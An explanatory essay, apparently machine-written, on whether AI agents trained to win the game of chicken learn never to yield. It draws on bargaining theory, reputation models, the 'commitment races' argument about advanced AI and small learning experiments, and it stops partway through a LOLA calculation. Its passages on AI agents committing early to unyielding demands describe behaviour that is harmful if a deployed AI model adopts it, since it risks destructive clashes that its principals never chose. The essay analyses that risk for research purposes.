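# Do AI systems trained to win games of chicken learn never to yield, and what follows for deployment?

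## The game of chicken and what "never yielding" means for a trained system

Chicken is a standard two-player game in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. It is named after a contest between drivers, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell described in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*. Two fast cars set off towards each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, and each driver has to keep the wheels of one side on the white line. Whoever swerves first loses face, but if nobody swerves, both drivers may die. Russell had nuclear diplomacy in mind, but the same pattern occurs in strikes, in tariff talks and on roads too narrow for two trucks. In each case, both sides want the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does.

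Developers now train AI systems to negotiate, drive and play games against one another, often by rewarding them for good results. This can cause problems in the game of chicken, where a driver who visibly cannot swerve beats any opponent who reacts sensibly. A system rewarded for winning may therefore learn never to swerve against any opponent, and two such systems would crash every time they met.

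### The payoffs

The payoffs below come from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021), a study of how pairs of learning programs behave when each can predict the other. In each cell, driver A's payoff comes first and driver B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| A goes straight | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

If B swerves, A gets 30 by swerving too and 40 by going straight, so A should go straight. If B goes straight, A gets 0 by swerving and −30 by going straight, so A should swerve. In game theory, a player's best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. Because the table is symmetrical, each driver's best response in chicken is the opposite of the other driver's move.

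An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 10 by going straight. Nor is a crash, because either could gain 30 by swerving. That leaves two equilibria in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. There is also a third, in which each driver chooses at random and goes straight a quarter of the time. Each of the one-sided equilibria gives 40 to the driver who goes straight and nothing to the other, compared with the 60 they would share if both swerved. Each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. The payoffs in the table don't determine who yields, so anything else that does, such as a custom, a reputation or a broken steering column, is worth up to 40 points to the driver it favours.

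The better-known prisoner's dilemma, in Hutter's version, differs from chicken only in that both players get 10 instead of −30 when neither cooperates. Going straight, there called defecting, is then the best response to whatever the other player does, even to a player who never yields. In chicken, the best response to such a player is to yield.

### Winning by giving up the choice

Suppose driver A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of B. A can now only go straight, so B gets 0 for swerving or −30 for crashing. B swerves, and A gets 40 because A has given up the option to swerve.

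The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained the general principle in *An Essay on Bargaining* with the sale of a house. A buyer to whom the house is worth $20,000 would like to pay $16,000. Saying he will pay no more achieves little, because the seller knows he would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse it, and the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

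A commitment, in this sense, means giving up the ability to choose otherwise later. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of teaching notes, says it works only if the other side can observe the move and the move is irreversible. If B cannot see whether A still has a steering wheel, B has little reason to believe A's claim to have thrown it away. Schelling points out that his house buyer's commitment is not fully irreversible, because the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet.

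The opponent also has to understand the situation and care about the crash. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, saw a bargaining advantage in seeming not to. In writings collected by the Hudson Institute, he imagined a negotiator who announces that one of the two parties has to be reasonable "and it is not going to be me". He called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality".

Commitment doesn't help when both sides commit. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, in a culture where a signed vow is absolutely binding. If the buyer signs a letter vowing to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller's letter, vowing to take no less than $19,000, is already on its way, there is no sale, although both would have preferred a price in between to no deal. Similarly, if both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels, they crash and each gets −30.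 Either driver would have won against an opponent who saw the move in time and could still steer. How likely that has to be before commitment is worthwhile depends on the payoffs.

### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent acts and receives a number, called a reward, for the result. An algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters (its internal settings) so that actions that brought high rewards become more likely. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A never-yield policy is a learned rule that goes straight, or holds its demand, whatever the other side does.

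The simplest such agent is a naive learner, which raises its own reward step by step and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. What it learns depends on the opponents it meets. If nine in ten of them swerve, going straight earns 33 points on average and swerving earns 27, so training pushes the agent towards going straight. If only half of them swerve, going straight earns 5 and swerving earns 15, so training pushes it towards swerving.

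The definition of the reward can matter just as much. In the payoff table, a crash loses 30 points. A developer might instead give one point for beating the opponent, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss. A crash then counts as a draw and scores better than yielding to an opponent who goes straight. Going straight becomes the best response to everything, so the agent is no longer learning chicken. "Training to win" can therefore mean maximising points, with a large penalty for crashing, or maximising victories, with almost no penalty. An experiment of the second type would provide little evidence about how agents behave when crashes are heavily penalised.

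Developers also choose whom the agent plays. Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies of itself, and cross-play means doing so against separately trained agents. The same policy can score very differently in the two settings. A never-yield policy scores −30 per round against its own copy and 40 against an outside agent that has learned to swerve. A policy of always swerving scores 30 per round in self-play but 0 against an outside agent that goes straight.

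Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that trains or deploys it. Hutter treats the principals as players in a game of their own, in which a move is submitting a learning agent. Schelling had already noted that a human representative whose instructions are visibly hard to change can hold a position that the principal could not hold in person. A company is in much the same situation if its negotiating software has fixed parameters and its counterparts know it, at least until it updates the software.

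### Commitment, habit, bluff and conditional rule

An agent that goes straight ten times out of ten may do so for different reasons. It may be under a binding commitment, because somebody has removed swerving from its list of actions or locked its instructions. It may have a learned habit, where it can still swerve but training has driven the probability close to zero. Such a habit need not be an attempt to influence the other driver, who may not know about it. The agent may be bluffing, and would swerve once it became clear that the other driver would not. Or it may follow a conditional rule, such as "I yield if you did last time", and have met only opponents who did not yield.

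Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), writing about the Cuban missile crisis, describe a threat as a response rule, under which the threatener will answer some action by the other side with one that hurts them both. Collins distinguishes threats and promises, which depend on what the other player does, from commitments, which do not.

Hutter's agents illustrate the distinction through four probabilities. One is the probability that an agent predicts its opponent's move before acting. The others are the probabilities that it swerves after making no prediction, after predicting a swerve, and after predicting that the opponent will go straight. An agent that never predicts, and never swerves without a prediction, goes straight unconditionally, which Hutter compares to throwing out the steering wheel. An agent that nearly always predicts, and answers a swerve with a swerve and straight with straight,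 follows a conditional rule. Because these agents can predict how each opponent will play against them, even a habit works as a commitment while it lasts. In most other settings, the opponent has to infer the habit from past play or gets no warning.

An observer often can't tell from past play alone which of the four is at work. Schelling remarked that observers can seldom tell a calculated tactic from an intuitive or inadvertent one. A tester who controls the opponent can distinguish the four better, and the table shows the behaviour to expect from each.

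| Why the agent goes straight | Against an opponent certain to go straight | Against an opponent that swerved last round | After more training against opponents that never move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | Straight | Straight | No change |
| Learned habit | Straight | Straight | Swerves more and more often |
| Bluff | Swerves | Straight | Still swerves |
| Conditional rule ("I yield if you did last time") | Straight, once it has seen the opponent's first move | Swerves | May learn to swerve regardless |

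Testing an agent against an opponent that never yields shows whether the agent is bluffing, because an agent that is free to choose will yield and get 0 rather than crash and get −30. The tester has to make clear to the agent that this opponent won't yield. Otherwise, an agent that expects most opponents to yield will go straight and look more stubborn than it is.

Commitment and habit produce the same moves, so telling them apart requires either examining the agent's design or training it further. Hutter notes that when both drivers are going straight, each step of naive learning favours swerving more. A habit should therefore fade with further training, though this may take a long time. An agent that almost never swerves rarely learns that swerving would give a better result, so its habit can survive long exposure to opponents that do not yield.

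In people, bluffing and resolve can be hard to tell apart. Schelling describes a buyer who feels firmly resolved, but only because he is convinced that the seller will give in. It is unclear whether he is bluffing, because he may not know what he would do if the seller held out. A test of an AI agent can set intention aside and record what the agent does when the other side holds out.

Whether an agent never yields because of a commitment or a habit matters in practice to its principal. A commitment is someone's decision, and it may be possible to release the agent from it, but a habit can cause a crash that nobody chose. If the other side couldn't have known about the habit, it had no chance to prevent the crash by giving way.

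### How bargaining compares

Much of the evidence on AI systems comes from negotiations over a price or a share, which resemble chicken. Holding to a demand corresponds to going straight, accepting the other side's figure corresponds to swerving, and ending with no deal because both sides held to incompatible demands corresponds to crashing. Schelling locates the difficulty in the range of prices that both sides would prefer to no deal. At any price in that range, at least one party would still accept a worse one if it had to, and the other knows it. They settle when one party concedes because it believes the other will not.

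The main difference is that offers in bargaining can move by degrees. A buyer at $16,000 and a seller at $19,000 can meet at $17,500, whereas two trucks on a one-lane road cannot each back up halfway and both get through. Schelling observes that drivers have no custom of bidding for the right of way; if they had, the standoff would become a haggle over price. Small steps also make commitments harder to believe, because a union would struggle to explain why it will hold firm at $2.07½ an hour and not at $2.02¼. Negotiators who want to look firm therefore tie their figure to a round number or to a principle such as profit sharing. They also have to be careful with concessions, because each one makes them look less firm to the other side.

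Because of these differences, a researcher needs to measure how much a negotiating agent concedes as well as whether it concedes at all. An agent that lowers its price by $50 when the gap is $3,000 has hardly yielded. A failed negotiation is also harder to interpret than a crash in chicken, because each side usually keeps its limit private and sometimes no price would have suited both. In that case, walking away was the right result for both sides.

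This raises three questions about AI systems. Does training to win produce policies that never yield, or bluffs and conditional rules that look similar from outside? Do never-yield policies keep winning when the agent faces not its training partners but agents that other principals have trained, possibly in the same way? Which training choices, such as the reward and the mix of opponents, produce an agent that yields when the other side will not?

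## What game theory predicts about refusing to yield

Never yielding is the better strategy if enough of the other players yield, and when the payoffs are known, a short calculation shows how many must do so. Most of the more elaborate theory deals with opponents this calculation leaves out, who also commit, keep records, wait each other out or hurry to commit first.

### The break-even share

Suppose an agent meets opponents at random, and a share x of them never yield. The rest adapt to what they see. They swerve when they face a never-yielder, and when two of them meet, both swerve. With Hutter's payoffs, an agent that never yields gets 40 from each adaptable opponent and −30 from each unyielding one, so on average it earns

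40(1 − x) − 30x = 40 − 70x.

An agent that adapts gets 30 from the first group and 0 from the second, which comes to

30(1 − x) + 0x = 30 − 30x.

The two payoffs are equal when x, the share of opponents who never yield, is 1/4. Never yielding earns more below that share and less above it.

The threshold is the gain from going straight against an opponent who swerves, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from going straight against one who does not. Here the gain is 10 points (40 instead of 30) and the loss is 30 (−30 instead of 0), so the threshold is 10/40. Another common way to score chicken gives both drivers 0 if both swerve, +1 to a driver who wins, −1 to one who yields and −100 to each in a crash. If a share x of opponents never yield, never yielding earns 1 − 101x and adapting earns −x, so the threshold is 1/100. With these payoffs, never yielding earns less than adapting even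 if only one opponent in fifty is unyielding.

The threshold also depends on how adaptable agents play against each other. If two of them toss a coin for the right of way instead of both swerving, each averages 20 points, and with Hutter's payoffs the threshold rises from 1/4 to 2/5. The more points adaptable agents earn with each other, the harder it is for a stubborn agent to outscore them.

A quarter is also the probability of going straight in the third equilibrium described earlier, where both drivers choose at random. A driver is willing to randomise only if both actions have the same expected score, which happens when the opponent goes straight a quarter of the time. Each driver then expects 22.5 points. A driver's average is the same whether every opponent goes straight a quarter of the time or a quarter of opponents always go straight and the rest always swerve.

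Evolutionary biologists study the second case as the hawk-dove game. Two animals contest a resource worth V. Hawks fight for it and doves retreat from hawks, while two doves each get half of it on average. If the loser of a fight suffers an injury of size C, and C is larger than V, the stable share of hawks is V/C. Hawks leave more offspring than doves when they are rarer than that, but fewer when they are more common, because they fight each other more often. With Hutter's payoffs, hawks settle at a quarter of the population. One meeting in sixteen is then a crash, and hawks and doves both average 22.5 points, compared with 30 in an all-dove population.

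If developers copy whichever agents earn most, the same process applies to software. Agents that never yield would neither die out nor take over, and their presence would leave everyone worse off. The economist Rasmusen describes a similar limit in a model of bargaining over a pie, in which whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown and so has less reason to be tough.

### When both sides commit

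In the break-even calculation, x is given, but in bargaining each side chooses whether to be a never-yielder and may have to decide without knowing what the other side has done.

In an essay that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling concludes that the first firm offer wins when vows are absolutely binding and each side knows the other's true limit. He borrows the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law. Two parties heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments, and the one who loses it last has to act. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop, and lets the other driver see it, leaves the other driver with the last clear chance to prevent a crash.

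When news travels slowly, the order in which the parties commit no longer determines who wins. Schelling notes that a party known to be unreachable then has an advantage, because no message from the other side can deter it from committing. A negotiating agent that ignores its counterpart's declarations has the same advantage, provided the counterpart knows it ignores them. But Schelling also warns that if a commitment demands more than the other side can concede, negotiations break down even when the commitment is well timed.

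Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, studied commitments that negotiators can take back if they accept a penalty. Both sides make a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns its penalty for backing down and then decides whether to hold or concede. Suppose two negotiators dividing 100 points each demand 70. Conceding leaves 30 minus the penalty, while no deal leaves nothing. A negotiator whose penalty is above 30 will hold out, and if both penalties are above 30, there is no deal.

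*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) summarises Crawford's result that disagreement is possible and that, when negotiators are unlikely to lose much by backing down, every equilibrium includes some chance of it. If a negotiator can usually retreat without losing much, an aggressive demand carries little risk, so both sides are tempted to make one, and occasionally neither finds retreat worthwhile. Similarly, a trained agent may open with a demand that usually works but that it has not always learned to withdraw.

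The same problem arises without the private costs. In *Disagreement and Authority*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) assume that each side knows the size of the surplus and that the other is rational. They also assume that commitments are irrevocable and cost a little to make. In the only equilibrium where both sides use the same strategy, they fail to agree with high probability. In the other equilibria, one side gets the entire surplus.

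The two economists reached a starker result in 2008 by assuming that attempts to commit can fail. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, negotiators can make these attempts only before the talks begin. Under these conditions, both sides try to commit, and if each attempt succeeds with probability q, they end in conflict with probability q². At a success rate of 90%, that is 81% of negotiations. Both sides try because a successful commitment can claim the whole surplus. If the other side's commitment holds, a negotiator gets nothing whether it gives in or refuses, so it loses only the small fee by trying to commit itself. If the other side's commitment fails, the attempt can win everything.

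Chicken differs here because giving in is much better than crashing. With Hutter's payoffs, suppose that each driver's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, and that drivers whose attempts fail behave like the adaptable opponents above. If the other driver is attempting to commit, attempting it too changes a driver's expected payoff by q(10 − 40q), which is positive only while q is below 1/4. Here q takes the place of x in the earlier calculation. Ellingsen and Miettinen's pessimism therefore applies best to haggling, where failing to reach a deal is about as bad for both sides as a very bad deal. Where a crash does real damage, a driver who learns in time that a rival is reliably committed has a reason to stay uncommitted.

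Commitments do less harm when they wear off. In *Tough negotiations* (2014), Ellingsen and Miettinen model commitments that lapse at random, after which negotiators can make new ones. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and settle when one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms. In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur found that as both players' power to commit goes to zero, outcomes approach the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for compromise. A habit of refusing to yield that later training can remove is more like these temporary commitments than a permanent one, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the window in chicken.

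In Chlass and Miettinen's *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (2025), human subjects could commit in advance to rejecting low offers. They did so, but less aggressively than theory predicts. An agent trained only on its score may not show the same restraint.

### A reputation for going straight

A player who meets many opponents can make up for early crashes if later opponents hear about them. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider one long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all the previous rounds. The opponents give some probability, however small, to the long-lived player always taking the action it would most like to commit to, which in chicken is going straight. Levine and Fudenberg prove that, as the long-lived player becomes more patient, its payoff in any equilibrium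 is at least close to what it would earn if its opponents believed it was committed to that action. With Hutter's payoffs, this is 40 a round.

In the MIT lecture *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) sets out a proof that limits how many times a player who always goes straight can crash. An opponent goes straight only if it puts the chance that the player will go straight at 1/4 or less. If the player goes straight anyway, the opponents' belief that the player is committed to going straight rises at least fourfold under Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a belief on new evidence). A belief that starts at 1% rises to at least 4%, then 16%, then 64%. Another fourfold increase would take it past 100%, so the player crashes at most three times.

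A player who never yields loses 90 points in three crashes, then earns 40 in each later round. By the sixth round this player is ahead of one who always swerves against opponents who go straight, but it takes 21 rounds to draw level with mutual swerving, which earns 30 a round. In the other scoring, where a crash loses 100 points, opponents yield as soon as they put the chance that the player will go straight above 1%, so those who start with a belief of 2% yield without any crash. A larger crash penalty therefore makes never yielding worse against opponents who never yield, but makes sensible opponents more willing to yield.

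A learner can benefit from this only if it looks beyond the next reward. An agent that adjusts after each round gets −30 up to three times before it earns anything, and may learn to swerve before then. The learner also needs opponents who can see its record. Many copies of one model could build such a record quickly if opponents know that the copies behave alike.

The result weakens when the opponents are long-lived too, because an opponent who sees a player go straight every time may still suspect that swerving will bring a worse punishment. This problem is largely absent in chicken, where going straight already holds the opponent to 0, the lowest payoff that can be forced on it. Wolitzky reports that in such games the reputation result survives if the player is much more patient than a patient opponent. It can fail between equally patient players. Atakan and Ekmekci, in *Reputation with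 Long Run Players*, recover it only under restrictions, including that players can see every earlier move and that moving first brings the largest possible advantage.

Reputations can also fade. Wolitzky describes work by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson on opponents who observe a player's actions imperfectly. Once these opponents are convinced that the player is committed, they attribute an occasional surprising signal to noise, so the player can sometimes deviate for a short-term gain. The deviations add up, and the opponents eventually learn that the player was never committed. A small, constant chance that the player's type changes can preserve the reputation effect, because opponents then never become certain of the type. For a deployed agent, a software update could provide that chance.

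### Two stubborn reputations and a long wait

If each side could believe the other will never yield, both have a reason to wait for the other to give in. Abreu and Gul (2000) analyse this case in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Two players divide a surplus that loses value to them as time passes. Each has a small probability of being an obstinate type, who demands a fixed share and never accepts less. A rational player imitates such a type, because any other offer would reveal that the player is rational, and it would then give in almost at once. Rational players therefore decide only when to concede, as in a war of attrition.

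Each player concedes at a rate that keeps the other just willing to wait. If player i demands a share aᵢ, player j demands aⱼ, and j's impatience is rⱼ, then i's rate of conceding is

rⱼ(1 − aᵢ) / (aᵢ + aⱼ − 1).

The numerator is what j loses per unit of time by delaying the share it could take now, and the denominator is what j gains if i concedes first. As time passes without a concession, each player grows more confident that the other really is obstinate. In equilibrium, both become certain at the same moment, and if neither has conceded by then, neither ever will.

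The weaker player sometimes has to concede at the start so that both players' reputations for obstinacy reach certainty at the same time. Suppose two equally patient players each have a 1% chance of being obstinate, and A demands 60% while B demands 70%. Under the formula, B concedes more slowly, so B's reputation would build up later than A's. B therefore concedes immediately with a probability of about 68%. If only one player in 10,000 is obstinate, that probability rises to 90%. This is why Abreu and Gul find that delay and waste disappear as obstinate types become very rare. B's larger demand puts it in the weaker position, and an agent trained to ask for as much as possible would have to learn this by losing.

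A few truly unyielding agents can therefore change how all the others behave, and even an agent that holds out for a long time may only be imitating them. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015) tested the model in a laboratory experiment and found that people did imitate the obstinate types. A learning agent might reach the same behaviour by trial and error, but it would also have to learn when to stop holding out, and the equilibrium requires a precise rate of conceding.

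### Racing to commit first

So far, the rules have set when players can commit. If players can choose the time themselves, each has a reason to commit early. Daniel Kokotajlo developed this argument for advanced AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post from August 2019 or earlier. It concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they make threats whenever they expect to benefit, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation is at stake. Among such agents, the first to commit controls what the others do.

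Who commits "first" depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that has already learned of the other's commitment is late, because it will adapt to that commitment. Learning about others is therefore risky, and each agent gains by committing before it knows much, although collectively they would do better to learn and think for longer.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems with no malice think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and punish bullying. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. Suppose there are 100 units to divide and A can use at most 50. The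 Nash solution gives A 50 and B 50, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 33 and B 67. If A has committed itself to the Nash solution and B to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their claims add up to 117. Each regards the other as the aggressor, so they are bound to fight when they meet years later.

Kokotajlo considers three objections. The first is that agents clever enough to commit themselves would foresee this danger and choose better commitments. He answers that the pressure to commit early works against the thinking that would reveal the danger. The second is that ruinous threats are rare among people. He replies that people cannot bind themselves by editing their own code, and that such threats do happen among humans, especially under anarchy. The third is that an agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now before the others do" would fall for so many similar arguments that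 it could do no harm. He hopes this is true but would not rely on it. He calls his claims "weakly held" and says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes a detailed case that capable agents can escape such races. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) According to the post, an agent has to commit before it examines the other side's commitment, but it can put off looking and think for as long as it likes. It should then commit, still without looking, to taking roughly half the pie and to a measured punishment for overlapping claims. In the post's example, both sides claim 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which it falls short of its own target. Both end up with 47%, a small loss.

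This works better when the claims are closer. Under the post's rule, every point of overlap destroys three points of pie. The two fairness formulas above overlap by nearly 17 points, so the rule leaves A with 17 and B with 33 and destroys half of the total. The post assumes that superintelligent agents would guess each other's claims much more closely than that.

Its author then found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its rule and yield to any opponent who became immovable without knowing about the exception. This avoids some fights and, by the exception's own terms, rewards nobody for exploiting it. But if agents adopt the exception, an opponent can again win by becoming immovable without knowing about it. The author now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap from escalating.

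A broader reason for optimism is that bullying works only if others give in, so an agent that expects to meet many who refuse has reason not to try it. Human societies also have long experience with norms that keep bullying from succeeding. Yet a refusal deters only agents that have not already committed. An agent that committed to a demand because it guessed that others would yield will carry out its threat even when they don't, and two agents with different ideas of fairness may each believe it is the one refusing to be bullied. Other proposals are to refuse unfair offers only with a chosen probability, or to agree beforehand on a safe Pareto improvement that makes failed bargaining less destructive. The dispute is over how much agents will know about each other when they commit, and no result in game theory settles that.

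### What the other side has to see

Suppose opponents know nothing about the driver they face and go straight a quarter of the time. A driver who secretly throws out the steering wheel earns 22.5 points, the same as for swerving. If every opponent sees the driver throw it out, the driver earns 40. The commitment therefore raises the driver's score only when opponents see it, in this case by 17.5 points.

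The arguments above differ in what has to be visible.

| Argument | What the other side observes | What changes if it observes something else |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling's binding vow | The vow, before making one of its own | If the vow arrives late, both may be bound and there is no deal |
| Crawford's costly retreat | The demand, but not the cost of withdrawing it | If the costs are public, neither side can pass off a cheap retreat as an expensive one |
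| Ellingsen and Miettinen's early commitments | Nothing until both have made their attempts | If one side sees a successful commitment first, it has no reason to pay for its own |
| Levine and Fudenberg's reputation | All past play | With no record, a crash teaches later opponents nothing |
| Abreu and Gul's obstinate types | The demand and how long it has stood, but not the type | If types are visible, imitation fails and rational players give in at once to obstinate ones |
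| Kokotajlo's race | The commitment, or enough of the agent's reasoning to predict it | If nobody can see or predict it, committing early gains nothing |

Levine and Fudenberg add the qualification that when players move in turn, different strategies can produce the same record. In a negotiation, for example, a buyer that accepts the first offer never finds out whether the seller would have lowered the price, so the seller can look firm or flexible without having been tested.

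When the drivers are programs, each can see the other's strategy almost completely. *Modal Chicken* describes programs that can prove facts about each other's code. NerveBot never swerves. CarefulBot swerves if and only if its opponent does not. AstuteBot reasons a step further and beats CarefulBot, but it also swerves against NerveBot. NerveBot therefore beats both of the others without doing any reasoning, and it crashes only against another program like itself. The post presents its proofs tentatively, but NerveBot's win over CarefulBot follows directly from their definitions.

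Being recognisable as a never-yielder matters less when opponents usually yield. In the break-even calculation, adaptable agents swerve for one another, so they would also swerve for a never-yielder they failed to recognise. An agent that has learned never to yield can therefore earn 40 a round without influencing anyone's beliefs. It needs only opponents that yield, and a developer can easily supply these by accident when choosing training partners.

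### From payoffs to training

Game theory can show whether never yielding is advantageous, given the payoffs and the mix of opponents, but not which strategy a particular training process will find. Training changes the agent's strategy step by step from some starting point, based only on the games the agent happens to play.

The set-up strongly affects what a learner ends up doing. In an idealised case, a naive learner raises or lowers its probability of going straight in proportion to the payoff from going straight minus the payoff from swerving. Against an opponent that goes straight with probability b, this difference is 10 − 40b. In self-play against its current copy, b is the learner's own probability, so it rises when it is below 1/4, falls when it is above, and settles at 1/4.

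The outcome is different when two separate learners train against each other. If A goes straight slightly more often than B, then B gains less from going straight than A does, and the gap between them widens until A always goes straight and B always swerves. A small difference at the start therefore decides which of them never yields. If two developers each train a pair like this and deploy the winners, the winners will crash when they meet, even though each was playing a best response to its own training partner. Real algorithms explore, remember and predict, so they may not follow these paths.

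Rare crashes add another difficulty because they can hide the losses from never yielding. Suppose that 2% of opponents never yield, under the scoring with a threshold of 1/100. An agent that always goes straight then loses about one point a game on average, compared with 0.02 points for one that adapts. Yet over 50 games, more than a third of the agents that always go straight would never meet an unyielding opponent and would win every game.

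## Experiments with small learning agents playing chicken

When two naive learners train against each other at chicken, one usually learns to always go straight and the other to always swerve. This has happened with agents that consist of a few adjustable numbers, with neural networks crossing a grid, and with a small language model. Since 2018, researchers have built learners designed to influence how the opponent learns. These learners beat naive ones more reliably, but some of them crash in most rounds when they play against learners of the same type.

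### Which naive learner ends up yielding

A small initial lead can decide which of two naive learners never yields. If a and b are the probabilities that drivers A and B go straight, then under Hutter's payoffs A's expected payoff is 10 − 40b higher for going straight than for swerving, and B's is 10 − 40a higher.

Suppose A starts by going straight 22% of the time and B 20%. Both are below the 25% threshold, so at first both learn to go straight more often. When A reaches 25%, B has only reached 21%, and training then makes B swerve more often. Because B yields more and more, A continues to 100%, so the initial difference of two percentage points determines which agent yields.

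Hutter's experiments, first circulated in 2020 and revised in 2021, ended the same way. His drivers began with every probability a small random amount away from one half. Those small differences determined which of the two naive learners came to go straight every time and which came to swerve every time. They averaged 20 points each, compared with the 30 they would have earned if both had swerved.

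Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, found the same split in a language model with two billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In their game, each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. The model reads a description of the game and the last round's moves, then answers S or G. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the model's parameters. In all ten runs with two naive learners, one player ended up going straight and the other swerving.

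A check in the same study showed that something as arbitrary as the letters used to name the moves can decide which player learns to yield. The researchers gave one of two naive learners a running count of earlier outcomes, and it won four runs out of five. But the untrained model already favoured this player, which went straight while the other swerved in 40% of the opening rounds. When the researchers renamed the opponent's moves from S and G to N and M, the opening bias reversed, and the player with the extra information lost all five runs.

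The pattern also appears when swerving takes time and space. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid. Each agent started at one edge and received a reward for reaching the opposite side. It received a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small one for every time step. The agents used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each possible move. They started either face to face or on paths that crossed at right angles.

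In both layouts, whichever agent found the reward first learned to take the straight path, and the other learned to keep out of its way. The second agent stepped aside when the two met head-on, and waited for the other to pass when their paths crossed. Reddi and Vinnicombe had thought that agents in identical positions might share the work of avoiding each other. But by their account of the payoffs, an agent that takes the avoiding route gets the same reward whatever the other does, so if both avoid, one detour is unnecessary. In this game, unlike Hutter's, the pair's total reward is therefore highest when one agent never yields.

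### Yielding to some opponents and not to others

With more than two agents, a learner can go straight against one opponent and swerve for another. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using an environment they built called Chicken Coop. In each episode, the agents play one round of chicken in random pairs. Each agent sees only which opponent it is facing. The researchers call one agent dominant over another if it plays the aggressive move more often than the other by at least a set margin.

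All 300 training runs produced a dominance hierarchy, and most populations developed a hierarchy unique to them. Some hierarchies were simple rankings, while others contained cycles, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. An agent in the middle of a ranking decides whether to yield based on which opponent it faces, so a tester who tried it against only one opponent might wrongly conclude that it never yields or always does.

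Rachum and colleagues then moved some of the trained agents into a population of untrained ones, which learned the same hierarchy. A new agent's role may therefore depend on the agents already in the population as well as on its own reward. Preliminary experiments also suggested that agents with higher learning rates form hierarchies that keep changing.

### How a learner can shape its opponent

Opponent shaping accounts for the opponent's learning, which naive learners ignore. Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), in 2018. To use LOLA, driver A needs to know driver B's current parameters and payoffs. Before each update, A calculates the step B would take as a naive learner and how changing A's own policy would alter that step. A then changes its policy in the direction that most improves its payoff after B's expected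 step.

The calculation below applies the general formula to the chicken payoffs and is not in Hutter's paper. A's expected payoff is

30 + 10a − 30b − 40ab.

A naive learner looks only at how this changes with a, which gives the familiar pull of 10 − 40b. A LOLA learner first predicts B's next probability of going straight, b′:

b′ = b + η(10 − 40a).

Here η is the anticipation rate, which sets how large a step A expects from B. A then puts b′ into its own payoff in place of b, and works out how the result changes with a. Because b′ itself depends on a, there is an extra term:

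10 − 40b′ + 40η(30 + 40a).

The part before the plus sign is the ordinary pull, calculated against the opponent that A expects to face after B's step. The rest is the shaping term. If A goes straight more often, going straight becomes less attractive to B, so B should learn to swerve more, which benefits A. With these or any other chicken payoffs, the shaping term is positive for every value of a, so it always pushes A towards going straight. In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding term is zero for players who cannot react to each other, because defecting is worth 10 points more whatever the other player does.

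Suppose both drivers use LOLA with an anticipation rate of 0.01, and both already go straight every time. The pull on a naive learner in A's position would be −30, towards swerving. The LOLA learner predicts that B's chance of going straight will drop from 100% to 70%. Against that opponent, the pull is only −18, and the shaping term adds 28, so the total is +10 and A keeps going straight. B makes the same calculation about A, so they continue to crash.

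Researchers usually have the learner adjust a number that can take any value, rather than the probability itself, and a function called the sigmoid converts that number into a probability between 0 and 1. The shaping term still pushes towards going straight, but its size now depends on how undecided the two drivers are. In first-order LOLA, which treats small changes as proportional, the sigmoid multiplies the shaping term by a(1 − a) × b²(1 − b)², but multiplies the naive pull only by a(1 − a).

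This makes shaping weaker near a crash. If both drivers go straight 90% of the time, the total push is towards going straight only if the anticipation rate is above about 0.9. If both go straight 99% of the time, the rate has to be above about 76. So two learners that reached this point gradually might still move back towards swerving.

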